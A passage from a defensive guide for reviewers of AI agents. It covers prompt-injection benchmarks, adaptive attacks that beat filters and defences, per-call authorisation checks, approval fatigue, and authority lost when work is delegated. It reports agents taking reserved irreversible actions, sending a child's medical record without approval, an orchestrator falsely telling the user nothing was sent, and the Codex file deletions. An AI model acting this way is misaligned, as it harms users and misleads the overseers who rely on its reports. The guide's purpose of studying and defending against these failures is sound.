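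MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as coming from planted text.

Fixed attacks had succeeded much less often, as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each one with the test its developers had used. The StruQ test, for instance, only required the model to output a particular phrase.

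On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Having many contestants helped, but a company with a public email address may also face many attackers.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken at all, so they didn't limit the attackers' computing power. The attacks on filters could also use the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. The results therefore give little indication of the resources a criminal would need for an attack. The researchers still consider filters somewhat useful because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

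Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already reported a similar finding in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where they bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. However, Nasr and colleagues tested no system-level defences.

### AutoDojo's less powerful attacker

*AutoDojo* does include system-level defences, and its attacker is closer to a real outsider. It doesn't know which defence is running and learns only whether an injection worked. A language model then rewrites the injection, for six rounds in total. The researchers tested ten defences on AgentDojo, using 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. These are the results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily fooled model:

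| Defence | Class | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions | Prompting | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
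| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Adaptive attacks sometimes succeed less often than fixed ones because the researchers didn't let the attacker reuse an existing injection. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

PIGuard's results show most clearly why a fixed attack is a poor test. It stopped every fixed attack but let more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeed. It also removed so much legitimate text that the agent completed a third fewer tasks. All four system-level defences kept the success rate of adaptive attacks below 8%. CaMeL had the lowest rate, and on the other four models attacks succeeded against it at most 1.8% of the time, but its agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks. On these results, Progent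 and ROPE seem to balance security and task completion better. Four of *AutoDojo*'s six authors also helped to develop ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

A good trade-off between security and utility may not hold on other tasks. On AgentDyn, Progent cut utility from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, utility was 43.3% and 25.0% for the same agents.

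Progent and DRIFT also did poorly when Shi and colleagues planted instructions in tool descriptions instead of tool results. Some of this text was meant to mislead the models that set the two defences' policies.

How well a defence works also depends on how much the user leaves open. *AutoDojo* sorted tasks by whether the user specified the whole action, left some details to outside content ("pay the bill in this file"), or left the action itself open ("do the tasks on my list"). With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything and in 54.2% when the action was open. Only four tasks were open, so the exact gap is uncertain. With system-level defences, attack success stayed at or below 11% in most such comparisons, partly because these defences often allowed only tools that read data when the request was vague, which keeps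 the agent safe but prevents it from finishing many of the tasks.

### Better models or better architecture?

Researchers disagree about whether better models can make injection manageable or whether only a different architecture can.

The best evidence that better models help defend against prompt injection is the fall in attack success rates. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within ten attempts 33.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, as The Decoder reported, and 0.7% of the time against the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The two tests may not have used the same attacks, but the drop is large. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases against GPT-5.5 with no architectural defence, and none succeeded. Adding CaMeL would have reduced GPT-5.5's utility without improving its security score.

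Training methods are also improving. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a model trained on simulated attacks also resisted stronger attacks it had not seen, and that this resistance carried over to agent tasks. It argues that a model alone can be very robust, and notes that sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted environment, have failed even though people believed they guaranteed security.

A low attack success rate on one benchmark can be badly misleading. With no defence, *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.8% of the time, but the same model obeyed injections in 79.5% of AgentRedBench's deliberately difficult scenarios. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's rate of zero as immunity. In a competition with more than 272,000 attempts, Gray Swan found that attackers could hijack every model it tested.

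Better models also help attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that stronger models are more capable of writing complex injections. It describes prompt injection as far from solved, although scores on some benchmarks leave little room for improvement.

There is also a theoretical argument for architectural defences. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way, unless something enforces a separation between them. The argument is limited because the proof concerns only perfect prevention. A model that obeyed one injection in ten million would fall short of that standard but still satisfy most owners.

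In practice, the two sides give similar advice. *SecPO* recommends combining robust models with filters and sandboxes, and the *Agent Swarms* paper recommends several layers of defence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends both using prompts to warn the model about outside text and designing the agent so that such text can't change its permissions. Stronger models may also lose less utility to architectural defences, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this was generally true of CaMeL.

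How much to rely on the model's own resistance rather than on architectural limits depends on the harm one successful attack could do. An assistant that only drafts summaries for a clerk to read can reasonably rely on a strong model. For an assistant that makes payments, the evidence favours architectural limits, because an attacker may need only one success and nobody has yet shown that a model's low attack success rate stays low against new attacks.

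### What to ask about a vendor's claim

A vendor may say that its product blocks 99% of prompt injections. The reviewer needs to know what that figure measured:

- Did the attackers adapt to the defence? Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence.
- How many attempts did they get? According to VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1% after 200 attempts. That is an improvement, but hardly protection.
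- How did the same agent do without the product? *AutoDojo*'s fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any product added to that agent could have claimed to stop more than 99% of those attacks.
- How many legitimate tasks did the agent complete with the product switched on, and how closely did those tasks resemble the owner's?
- Which routes did the test cover? A result for emails may not apply to retrieved documents, tool descriptions or stored memory.
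- If the vendor claims a guarantee, what exactly does it guarantee, and what does it treat as trusted? The reviewer should ask to see the policies and find out who will update them when the owner adds a tool.
- Which arguments can outside text still set? For the invoice assistant, the reviewer can send an ordinary-looking invoice that contains no instructions and names the wrong bank account, ask the assistant to pay it, and see whether any code refuses the payment.

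## Checking who authorises each tool call

When the invoice assistant proposes to pay an ordinary-looking invoice that names the wrong bank account, a check outside the model has to block the payment. Many hosts have no such check because their developers treated giving the agent a tool as permission for every use of it, so the model's output alone determines who is paid and how much.

### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

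*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that people often confuse. Capability gating decides which tools the model can call. Per-call authorisation decides whether a particular call, with its actual arguments, is allowed for this user in this session. For example, a host that gives a finance sub-agent a payment tool has decided that the sub-agent can make payments, but not whether any particular payment is allowed.

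Many hosts also check each call against a schema, which sets the type and format of every argument. This check rejects a call with a missing account number or an amount written in words, but it can't detect an attacker's account number, because that has the same format as a supplier's.

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, looked for per-call authorisation in the public code of three kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, all three restricted the available tools, but none had a check on argument values that fails closed, that is, one that refuses any call it can't confirm is allowed.

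| Kit | What limits the agent by default | What the kit does with the model's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The developer's list of tools | Finds the named tool, usually checks the arguments' format, and runs it |
| LlamaIndex | The developer's list of tools | Checks that the named tool exists and passes the arguments to it |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of actions and the permissions of the Stripe key | Forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values |

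Developers can add stronger checks, for example by using LangChain's optional component for human approval or by writing an approval step into a LlamaIndex tool. The audit therefore shows what the kits check by default, and some agents built with them may be better protected. It covers specific versions of the code and leaves out Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make its own checks. Mellafe Zuvic describes the gaps as design choices that leave these checks to developers, and doesn't claim that the kits contain a software vulnerability.

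To demonstrate the effect, he connected LangChain to a simulated merchant account and gave it a tool call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker. LangChain ran the call, and LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. He had written the call in advance, so these tests don't show how often a model would propose one. His separate test of 27 models offers some evidence of that. Under attack, 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models, though some models in each group did far worse than the rest. An owner who moves to a cheaper model may depend much more on whatever checks the calls.

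### One payment, five checks

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model. Suppose the finance sub-agent proposes to pay $4,200 to an account number from an emailed invoice. ScopeGate would check the call in this order:

1. Scope: does the company's policy cover this tool? It covers the payment tool, so the call goes on. ScopeGate refuses any tool the policy doesn't list, including one whose name the model has misspelled.
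2. Authorisation: are the restricted arguments on their lists of permitted values? The policy permits payments only to verified supplier accounts. The account in the email isn't one of them, so ScopeGate refuses the call here. Had the invoice given the supplier's verified account, the call would have gone on.
3. Money ceiling: is the amount a finite number between zero and the limit? If the limit is $10,000, then $4,200 passes.
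4. Protection against duplicates: has the host supplied an idempotency key? This is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every check, and it treats any error along the way as a refusal.

An early version of ScopeGate accepted an amount of NaN, the special value for "not a number". NaN isn't greater than any limit, so a check that only rejected amounts above the limit let it through. A reviewer who tests a payment limit should try strange values as well as large ones.

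The corrected version of ScopeGate refused all 48 of the altered calls that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for it. An automated attacker that received the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and none succeeded. ScopeGate also accepted all ten legitimate calls in a test with two models. Ten calls are too few to show that wrongful refusals would be rare in everyday use, since the Wilson interval for their true rate extends to 28%.

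Some bad payments would still pass all five checks. ScopeGate doesn't compare a payment with the user's request, so it would allow one to a verified supplier even if the clerk had asked only for a summary. It would also allow payment of an inflated invoice if the amount was below the ceiling. The ceiling applies to each call, not to the session, so 20 payments of $9,900 with 20 different keys would pass too. The duplicate check only confirms that a key is present, so the payment service still has to recognise repeated keys and act on them.

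### Keeping the decision outside the model

A policy decision point compares each tool call with the policy and allows or refuses it, and a policy enforcement point stops the calls that the decision point refuses. ScopeGate does both jobs. A company can run it inside the agent's own software, in a small program alongside the agent, or at a gateway that carries all the tool traffic.

Where the check runs matters less than whether the agent can get around it. If the agent can run commands on a machine that stores the payment key, it may be able to contact the payment company directly, and the check on the payment tool won't help. The reviewer can search her map for every place where the payment key works and confirm that each route passes through the same check.

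The model must also have no way to change the policy. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy should come from a model's output, even when the company first writes it, and that it should stay fixed for the whole conversation. If the agent can't edit the list of approved accounts, an injection that changes the account number in a proposed payment can't also add that number to the list. But if the agent can add suppliers to the database that the list comes from, an attacker can get around the check with two calls, one to add a supplier and one to pay it.

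*Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, ranks companies on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, agents have blanket access to tools and rely on their own reasoning to decide what they may do. Gateway policies that refuse calls by default and cover each call's parameters appear only at the fourth level. AWS sells such a gateway, but the mistakes the guidance lists are easy to make with any product. Some companies check the values that users type but not those the model generates. Others list approved tools only in a document, which doesn't stop an agent from calling unlisted ones.

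Many developers try to set permissions in the prompt instead. *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user asked, uses such prompts in its experiments. One lists the permitted tools and forbids all others, and another tells the model to access only the data it needs. These instructions may well make a forbidden call less likely, but if the model proposes one anyway, the host runs it. A reviewer can check whether a rule is enforced or only stated in the prompt by inserting the forbidden call herself, as Muruaga did, and seeing whether the host refuses it.

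### Checking where an argument came from

Fixed lists suit a company that knows its suppliers, but are awkward for a personal assistant whose user may want to pay someone new. Li and colleagues' defence, ToolFence, determines what is permitted from the user's request.

Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model reads the request along with tool specifications that the host's owner has reviewed. It writes a set of permissions for the task. Each one names a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and a rule for every argument:

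- A sensitive value must match the user's request or a trusted record exactly.
- A derived value must come from a particular source that the agent has read in this session, such as the bill the user named.
- A free value, such as the wording of a note, is up to the agent.

Ordinary code then compares every call with these permissions. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a certain bill, and a message from elsewhere supplies a different account. The tool and the amount match the user's request, so checking either would not reveal the problem. ToolFence blocks the payment because the account didn't come from the bill. If the bill itself is fraudulent, however, ToolFence allows the payment because the account did come from the bill.

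Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. These are the results for an agent based on Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attack arrives | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Utility without attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool results and memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
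| AgentLAB | Several records read over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

ToolFence reduces utility much less than CaMeL, which lowered the same agent's utility on AgentDojo by 23 points. However, none of the attacks were adapted to ToolFence, and defences with equally good results have failed against adaptive attacks. AgentLAB's attacks were the hardest to stop because they spread their instructions over several records, until a malicious step looked like a normal part of the job.

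The argument rules account for much of the protection. When the researchers removed them from an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, attack success on ASB rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. In another experiment, they collected 285 unauthorised calls and added one type of check at a time. Checking only the tool's name stopped 31 calls. Checking where the values came from stopped another 23, and checks on the stage of the task and the number of uses stopped another 113 each. The last two counts are high partly because the researchers had added calls that broke exactly those rules. The five calls that passed every check all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

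In this kind of attack, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, the agent takes the action the user wanted but with a value the attacker supplied. Their defence, AuthorityFlow, traces each important argument back to the text that supports it. It then checks whether the text does support the value and whether its source has the authority to set that value for this task. For example, a customer review may be a good guide to whether a restaurant is noisy, but not to where the restaurant should send its refunds.

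They built a benchmark of 144 tasks, each with and without an attack. With an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, the results were as follows:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 86.8% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |

Defences that look for planted instructions did badly, as expected when an attack may contain none. CaMeL was by far the safest but completed fewer than half the tasks. AuthorityFlow reduced utility by about eight points. Under attack, its agent completed only 27% of tasks, because blocking a payment leaves the task unfinished. Adding a step that looks for a properly supported value and checks it again raised this to 58%.

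AuthorityFlow uses a second model to make these judgements, so its protection depends on that model. When Llama 3.3 70B was the second model, attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time and utility without attack fell to 62.5%.

ToolFence uses models as well, both to write the initial permissions and to consider requests for more during the task. This breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy should come from a model. The disagreement is partly about how much harm a refusal does. When Li and colleagues switched off the additional permissions, attack success barely changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. For a payment tool with a stable list of payees, a fixed list seems the better choice, because a clerk can deal with the occasional new supplier. A general assistant would refuse too much under such a list, so its owner may have to let a model make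 some of the decisions. The two approaches also combine well. ToolFence could check that the user asked for a payment, and a fixed list could check that the company may pay that account.

### Permitted actions that are dangerous together

Checking tool calls one at a time can miss a theft carried out through a series of permitted calls. For example, a clerk may be allowed to use an assistant to read the accounts inbox and email suppliers. If the assistant reads one supplier's bank details and then emails them to another supplier, both calls pass because they use permitted tools and the recipient is on the approved list. Surapani and colleagues single out limits on the combined effect of a series of permitted calls as a requirement that existing mechanisms largely fail to meet.

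Since nobody has a good general check on sequences, the published rules restrict the ingredients. One is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a design rule with somewhat broader categories. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
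- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the owner needs another reliable way to validate them.

The invoice assistant has all three properties, and its owner could remove any one of them. Accepting mail only from trusted senders would remove A, but this offers little protection if an attacker could control a real supplier's account. Denying the assistant private data would remove B but defeat its purpose. Restricting C is the most practical option. The owner could let the assistant write only to approved recipients, or have someone check each draft before the assistant sends it. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, an agent could search the web without access to private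 data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Starting a new session doesn't necessarily help. The finance sub-agent has its own new conversation and seems to lack property A, but the assistant's handoff can bring text from an email into that conversation.

Posting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to part of Meta's rule, pointing out that A and C can do harm together even without access to anything private. With Cline's report-sorting agent, for example, the danger came from the files it shared with a more privileged process, not from secrets on its own machine. Meta could correctly reply that the shared files made the agent a sensitive system, but someone applying the rule would have had to know about those files already.

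Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule isn't meant to cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer. It also fails if the person supervising the agent approves requests without checking them.

Property C is easy to underestimate because data can leave without any obvious "send" tool. EchoLeak sent data out through the address of an image. The travel assistant in Meta's example may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself, because an agent can write private data into an address. A reviewer looking for outward channels should therefore include web requests, links, images and anything else that makes one computer contact another.

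### Tokens and scopes in MCP

When an agent uses remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, much of its authority comes from access tokens. A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". The MCP specification released in July has detailed rules for tokens and scopes, but they apply only to servers that use authorisation.

The host's client must name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens that were not issued for it, and it must not forward the tokens it receives to another service. Otherwise, it could become a confused deputy by forwarding a token that its caller had no right to use with that service. To call another service, the server must get a separate token, for instance through token exchange. Model Context Protocol (2026) also ties a client's identifying credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, so the client can't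 reuse them with a different one.

Scopes are less tightly controlled. The server should tell the client which scopes a request requires, and the client should ask only for those. If the server doesn't, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but a developer can put every permission on it. A reviewer should compare the list with the scopes in a real token.

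Permissions also tend to build up during a session. When a token lacks a scope, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, and retries the call. The Agentic AI Foundation says clients should keep their earlier scopes so that they don't lose one permission when they gain another. This is convenient for a long task, but an agent that needed permission to delete one file at nine o'clock may still have it at five. The reviewer can check a token from the end of a long session as well as one from the beginning.

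A scope such as "payments:write" has the same weakness as a list of tools, because it covers a payment of any size to anyone. The specification allows a server to base the scopes a call needs on its arguments, so a payment server could require an additional scope for any sum above $1,000. Each server's developer chooses whether to do this.

### What a sandbox can and cannot restrict

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. It is particularly useful for agents that write and run code, because nobody can list every harmful command in advance, but a sandbox can block all network traffic regardless of which command causes it. Meta recommends running a research agent's browser in a sandbox with no saved logins, so that a hijacked agent has no accounts to misuse.

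A sandbox takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. Owners then make exceptions, and each exception is a possible way out of the sandbox. A reviewer should therefore test the sandbox as currently configured, by trying to reach a forbidden file and an outside address from inside it.

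A sandbox also can't block harmful uses of a connection it has to allow. The finance sub-agent needs to reach the payment company, and a payment to a thief uses the same connection as a payment to a supplier. The sandbox only restricts where the agent can act, so the owner still needs a check on the arguments of each tool call.

### When people approve by habit

Many owners rely on a person to make that final check. The best figures on how well this works come from Claude Code, which traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

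Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Even so, human approval would have to catch far more clearly dangerous commands before an owner could depend on it.

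Many users remove the approval requests. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Nearly all of these rules allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The reviewer should therefore examine the settings on users' machines, because the company's policy may require approvals that hardly anyone is still asked to give.

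Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model judge each risky action. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so a persuasive agent or a planted instruction cannot easily influence it. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so part of that difference may come from the kind of work they do, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

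The second model also makes mistakes. In the March tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in Anthropic's own sessions. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, when a user had asked Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

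People seem to pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of individual actions. They may have rejected many plans because they were poor ideas, but they evidently read them. An owner can take advantage of this by asking for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter. For the invoice assistant, that could mean one request for each day's payments, another for any change of bank account, and none for reading mail.

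The request must also contain enough information for a proper decision. The prompt "Allow make_payment?" names only the tool. To approve a payment, the clerk needs to know the payee, the full account number, the amount and the invoice it settles. She also needs to know where the account number came from and whether it differs from the one the company last used. For an outgoing email, Meta's guidance is that the person should check the contents of the draft. She would also need the recipient's full address.

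The host should build the approval display from the tool call itself, because an injection that controls the agent can also control any description the agent writes. The clerk's approval should cover only the call she saw. A reviewer can test this by approving a payment, changing one digit of the account number before the host sends it, and checking whether the host asks again. The reviewer can also submit the approved call twice to check that one approval does not authorise two payments.

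## Checking what happens to authority when work is delegated

Checking a tool call requires knowing what the user allowed, and that information can be lost when one agent hands work to another. The sub-agent that makes the call may receive only another model's account of the user's request.

### How a request for a summary becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues trace this failure through the invoice assistant in six steps:

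1. A clerk asks the assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox. Her request permits reading and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads an email that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The assistant passes the payment to the finance sub-agent without mentioning that the clerk's request was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
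6. The payment company authenticates the caller, but it can't tell that an email prompted the call.

The limit disappears at step 4. Before then, the assistant has been misled but can't spend anything because it has no payment tool. After step 4, each component acts reasonably on the information it has. The sub-agent gets a payment task from its orchestrator, its usual source of tasks, and its credential permits payments.

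The limit can also be lost without an attacker, because an orchestrator summarises the task for each sub-agent and may omit what the user ruled out. Surapani and colleagues add that users seldom state their limits in a form that software can enforce. "Summarise and send the report" states a goal but leaves a model to work out the recipients and the permitted steps. They suggest recording the limits in an authorisation envelope, a structured list of the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far agents may delegate the work. A reviewer can check whether the host keeps such a record. If the clerk's limit exists only as text in a prompt, it is lost once a model fails to pass it on.

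### MasDrift: exceeding authority without an attacker

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. The benchmark, published in August, has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task requires some preparatory work and forbids certain other actions until the user approves them.

In one task, the user wants the agents to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch for approval. The agents can query the payment queue, fetch purchase orders and draft the batch. They also have working tools for issuing the payments and posting them to the accounts, but the user has reserved both actions. Tasks have an average of 11 tools and three reserved actions, and 99% of all reserved actions are irreversible. No document contains planted instructions, so the only pressure on the agents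 is to finish the job.

Xu and colleagues gave these tasks to a single agent, to networks of equal peers, and to trees in which supervisors (their word for orchestrators) divide the work among workers. A one-level tree has one supervisor and two workers, and a three-level tree has seven supervisors and eight workers. A program checked the tool calls for reserved actions and completed steps. The figures below are averages for five models:

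| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% | 6 |
| Two peers | 0.8% | 87.0% | 10 |
| Four peers | 0.8% | 86.3% | 10 |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 85.7% | 10 |
| One-level tree | 2.7% | 93.9% | 15 |
| Two-level tree | 11.7% | 98.1% | 33 |
| Three-level tree | 19.8% | 98.6% | 69 |

No model exceeded 1% when it worked alone. Delegation trees completed more tasks, but the third level raised completion by only half a percentage point and increased unauthorised actions by eight points.

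The eight-peer network and the three-level tree have the same number of agents doing the work, so the number of agents doesn't explain the difference. The number of tool calls explains part of it, since each call is another chance to take a reserved action. But the three-level trees also had a higher rate of unauthorised calls, about 1.1% compared with 0.07% for a single agent.

Differences in the prompts may also have contributed to the gap. The single agent's prompt made it responsible "for staying within what the user asked for", while the workers were urged to use every relevant tool and finish everything in the handoff. But supervisors had to state the user's limits under a separate heading in each handoff, and the peers stayed below 1% without that instruction. An owner with different prompts could see a different rate.

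Peer networks weren't safer in every respect. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, sensitive information reached the wrong audience in 14–18% of tasks in the three peer networks, compared with 8–11% in the three trees.

### Where the limit goes missing

In one run, a user asked a team of agents to prepare a child's immunisation record for a nurse to review before anything went to the child's school. The top supervisor passed this limit on correctly to two lower supervisors, but one of them sent its two workers handoffs with no task message. One worker restated the task as providing the record to the school, and both workers sent the record. The other half of the team, which had received the limit, stopped at a draft. The top supervisor then told the user that nothing had gone to the school. A reviewer who read only the final answer would have missed the disclosure, so reviewers should compare the agent's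 account with the log of tool calls.

Lost limits can't account for all the trees' unauthorised actions, although Xu and colleagues blame them for the trees' poor results. They used a language model as a judge to compare each handoff with the user's original limit, and 88% of the losses it found were at the first handoff. But three-level trees of Gemini 3.1 Pro took reserved actions in 23% of tasks, while the judge found a weakened or missing limit in only 1%. In most of the runs with reserved actions, the limit apparently reached the worker, which broke it anyway. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses that people had identified in a validation sample, which is far too few to explain the difference.

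The paper's counts of lost limits should be treated with some caution because they are inconsistent. For Qwen3.7 Plus, the percentages imply about 55 lost limits, but the breakdown by handoff lists 733. The counts of unauthorised actions are more reliable because they come from fixed rules applied to the tool calls. A reviewer should check both whether a limit reaches the agent receiving the work and whether any code enforces it there.

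### A strong orchestrator with cheap sub-agents

Many owners save money by using an expensive model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones as sub-agents. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol as the top supervisor and GPT-5.4 Nano in every other position. Averaged over the tree arrangements, the mixed team took unauthorised actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol teams and 9.4% for all-Nano teams. In the three-level tree, the mixed team's rate was 39.5%.

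The judge found a weakened or missing limit in about half of the tree runs that Sol led, whichever model did the work. Sol workers still rarely took a reserved action, but Nano workers often did. The all-Sol rate is less certain than the others because the paper's token totals and counts of lost limits are consistent with 200 tasks per arrangement, not 600. Even so, the gap between Sol and Nano workers is too large to be explained by chance. An owner who tested only a single Sol agent or an all-Sol team would have had no warning of how the cheaper team with Nano workers would behave.

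### The Codex file deletions

Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident involving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a real example of lost authority. By their account, a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of his home directory. OpenAI confirmed that such deletions happened, but its statement doesn't establish that a handoff caused them.

Willison (2026) reproduces the statement by Thibault Sottiaux, the engineer who leads Codex. Sottiaux said OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex had full access to the machine and ran without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that gives the home directory's location, to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux did not mention sub-agents or handoffs.

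The evidence that sub-agents were involved comes from users' reports. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer said a review sub-agent had misinterpreted HOME during a cleanup and run the command that deleted his files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports a similar complaint from the developer Joey Kudish, who said a sub-agent had received an incorrect or incomplete path. Kudish's case is closest to a delegation failure because the handoff apparently carried bad information, but the error was in the path, not in a limit on authority.

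Xu and colleagues also write that the user's request had never authorised full access. Sottiaux said only that full access mode was on. Xu and colleagues may have a point, because Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent* reports that OpenAI later closed a route by which that mode could come on unintentionally. OpenAI also made Codex verify the target of a deletion before running it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but accepted that they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode.

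By every account, the agent that deleted the files had far more access than it needed to clean up one project. If the host had confined it to the project directory, the same mistake could not have destroyed the user's files outside that directory.

### Attenuation as set intersection

Attenuation narrows authority at each handoff. Muruaga proposes a system called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), which calculates the sub-agent's authority as an intersection of sets. An agent's scope *S* has four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the actions it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it must not perform (*X*). When an orchestrator with scope *S*₁ hands work to a sub-agent whose role has scope *S*₂, the sub-agent gets

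(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The first three parts keep only what both scopes allow. The last part keeps every prohibition from either scope, so prohibitions can only accumulate.

Suppose the clerk's request for a summary gives the invoice assistant the actions {read inbox, look up supplier}. The finance sub-agent's role covers {look up supplier, make payment}. The intersection is {look up supplier}, so the sub-agent can check a supplier's name but can't pay anyone, whatever instructions the handoff contains. If the clerk had asked the assistant to pay an invoice, both the assistant's set and the intersection would have included "make payment". In Surapani and colleagues' example, the sub-agent acted with the full permissions of its role, regardless of the clerk's request.

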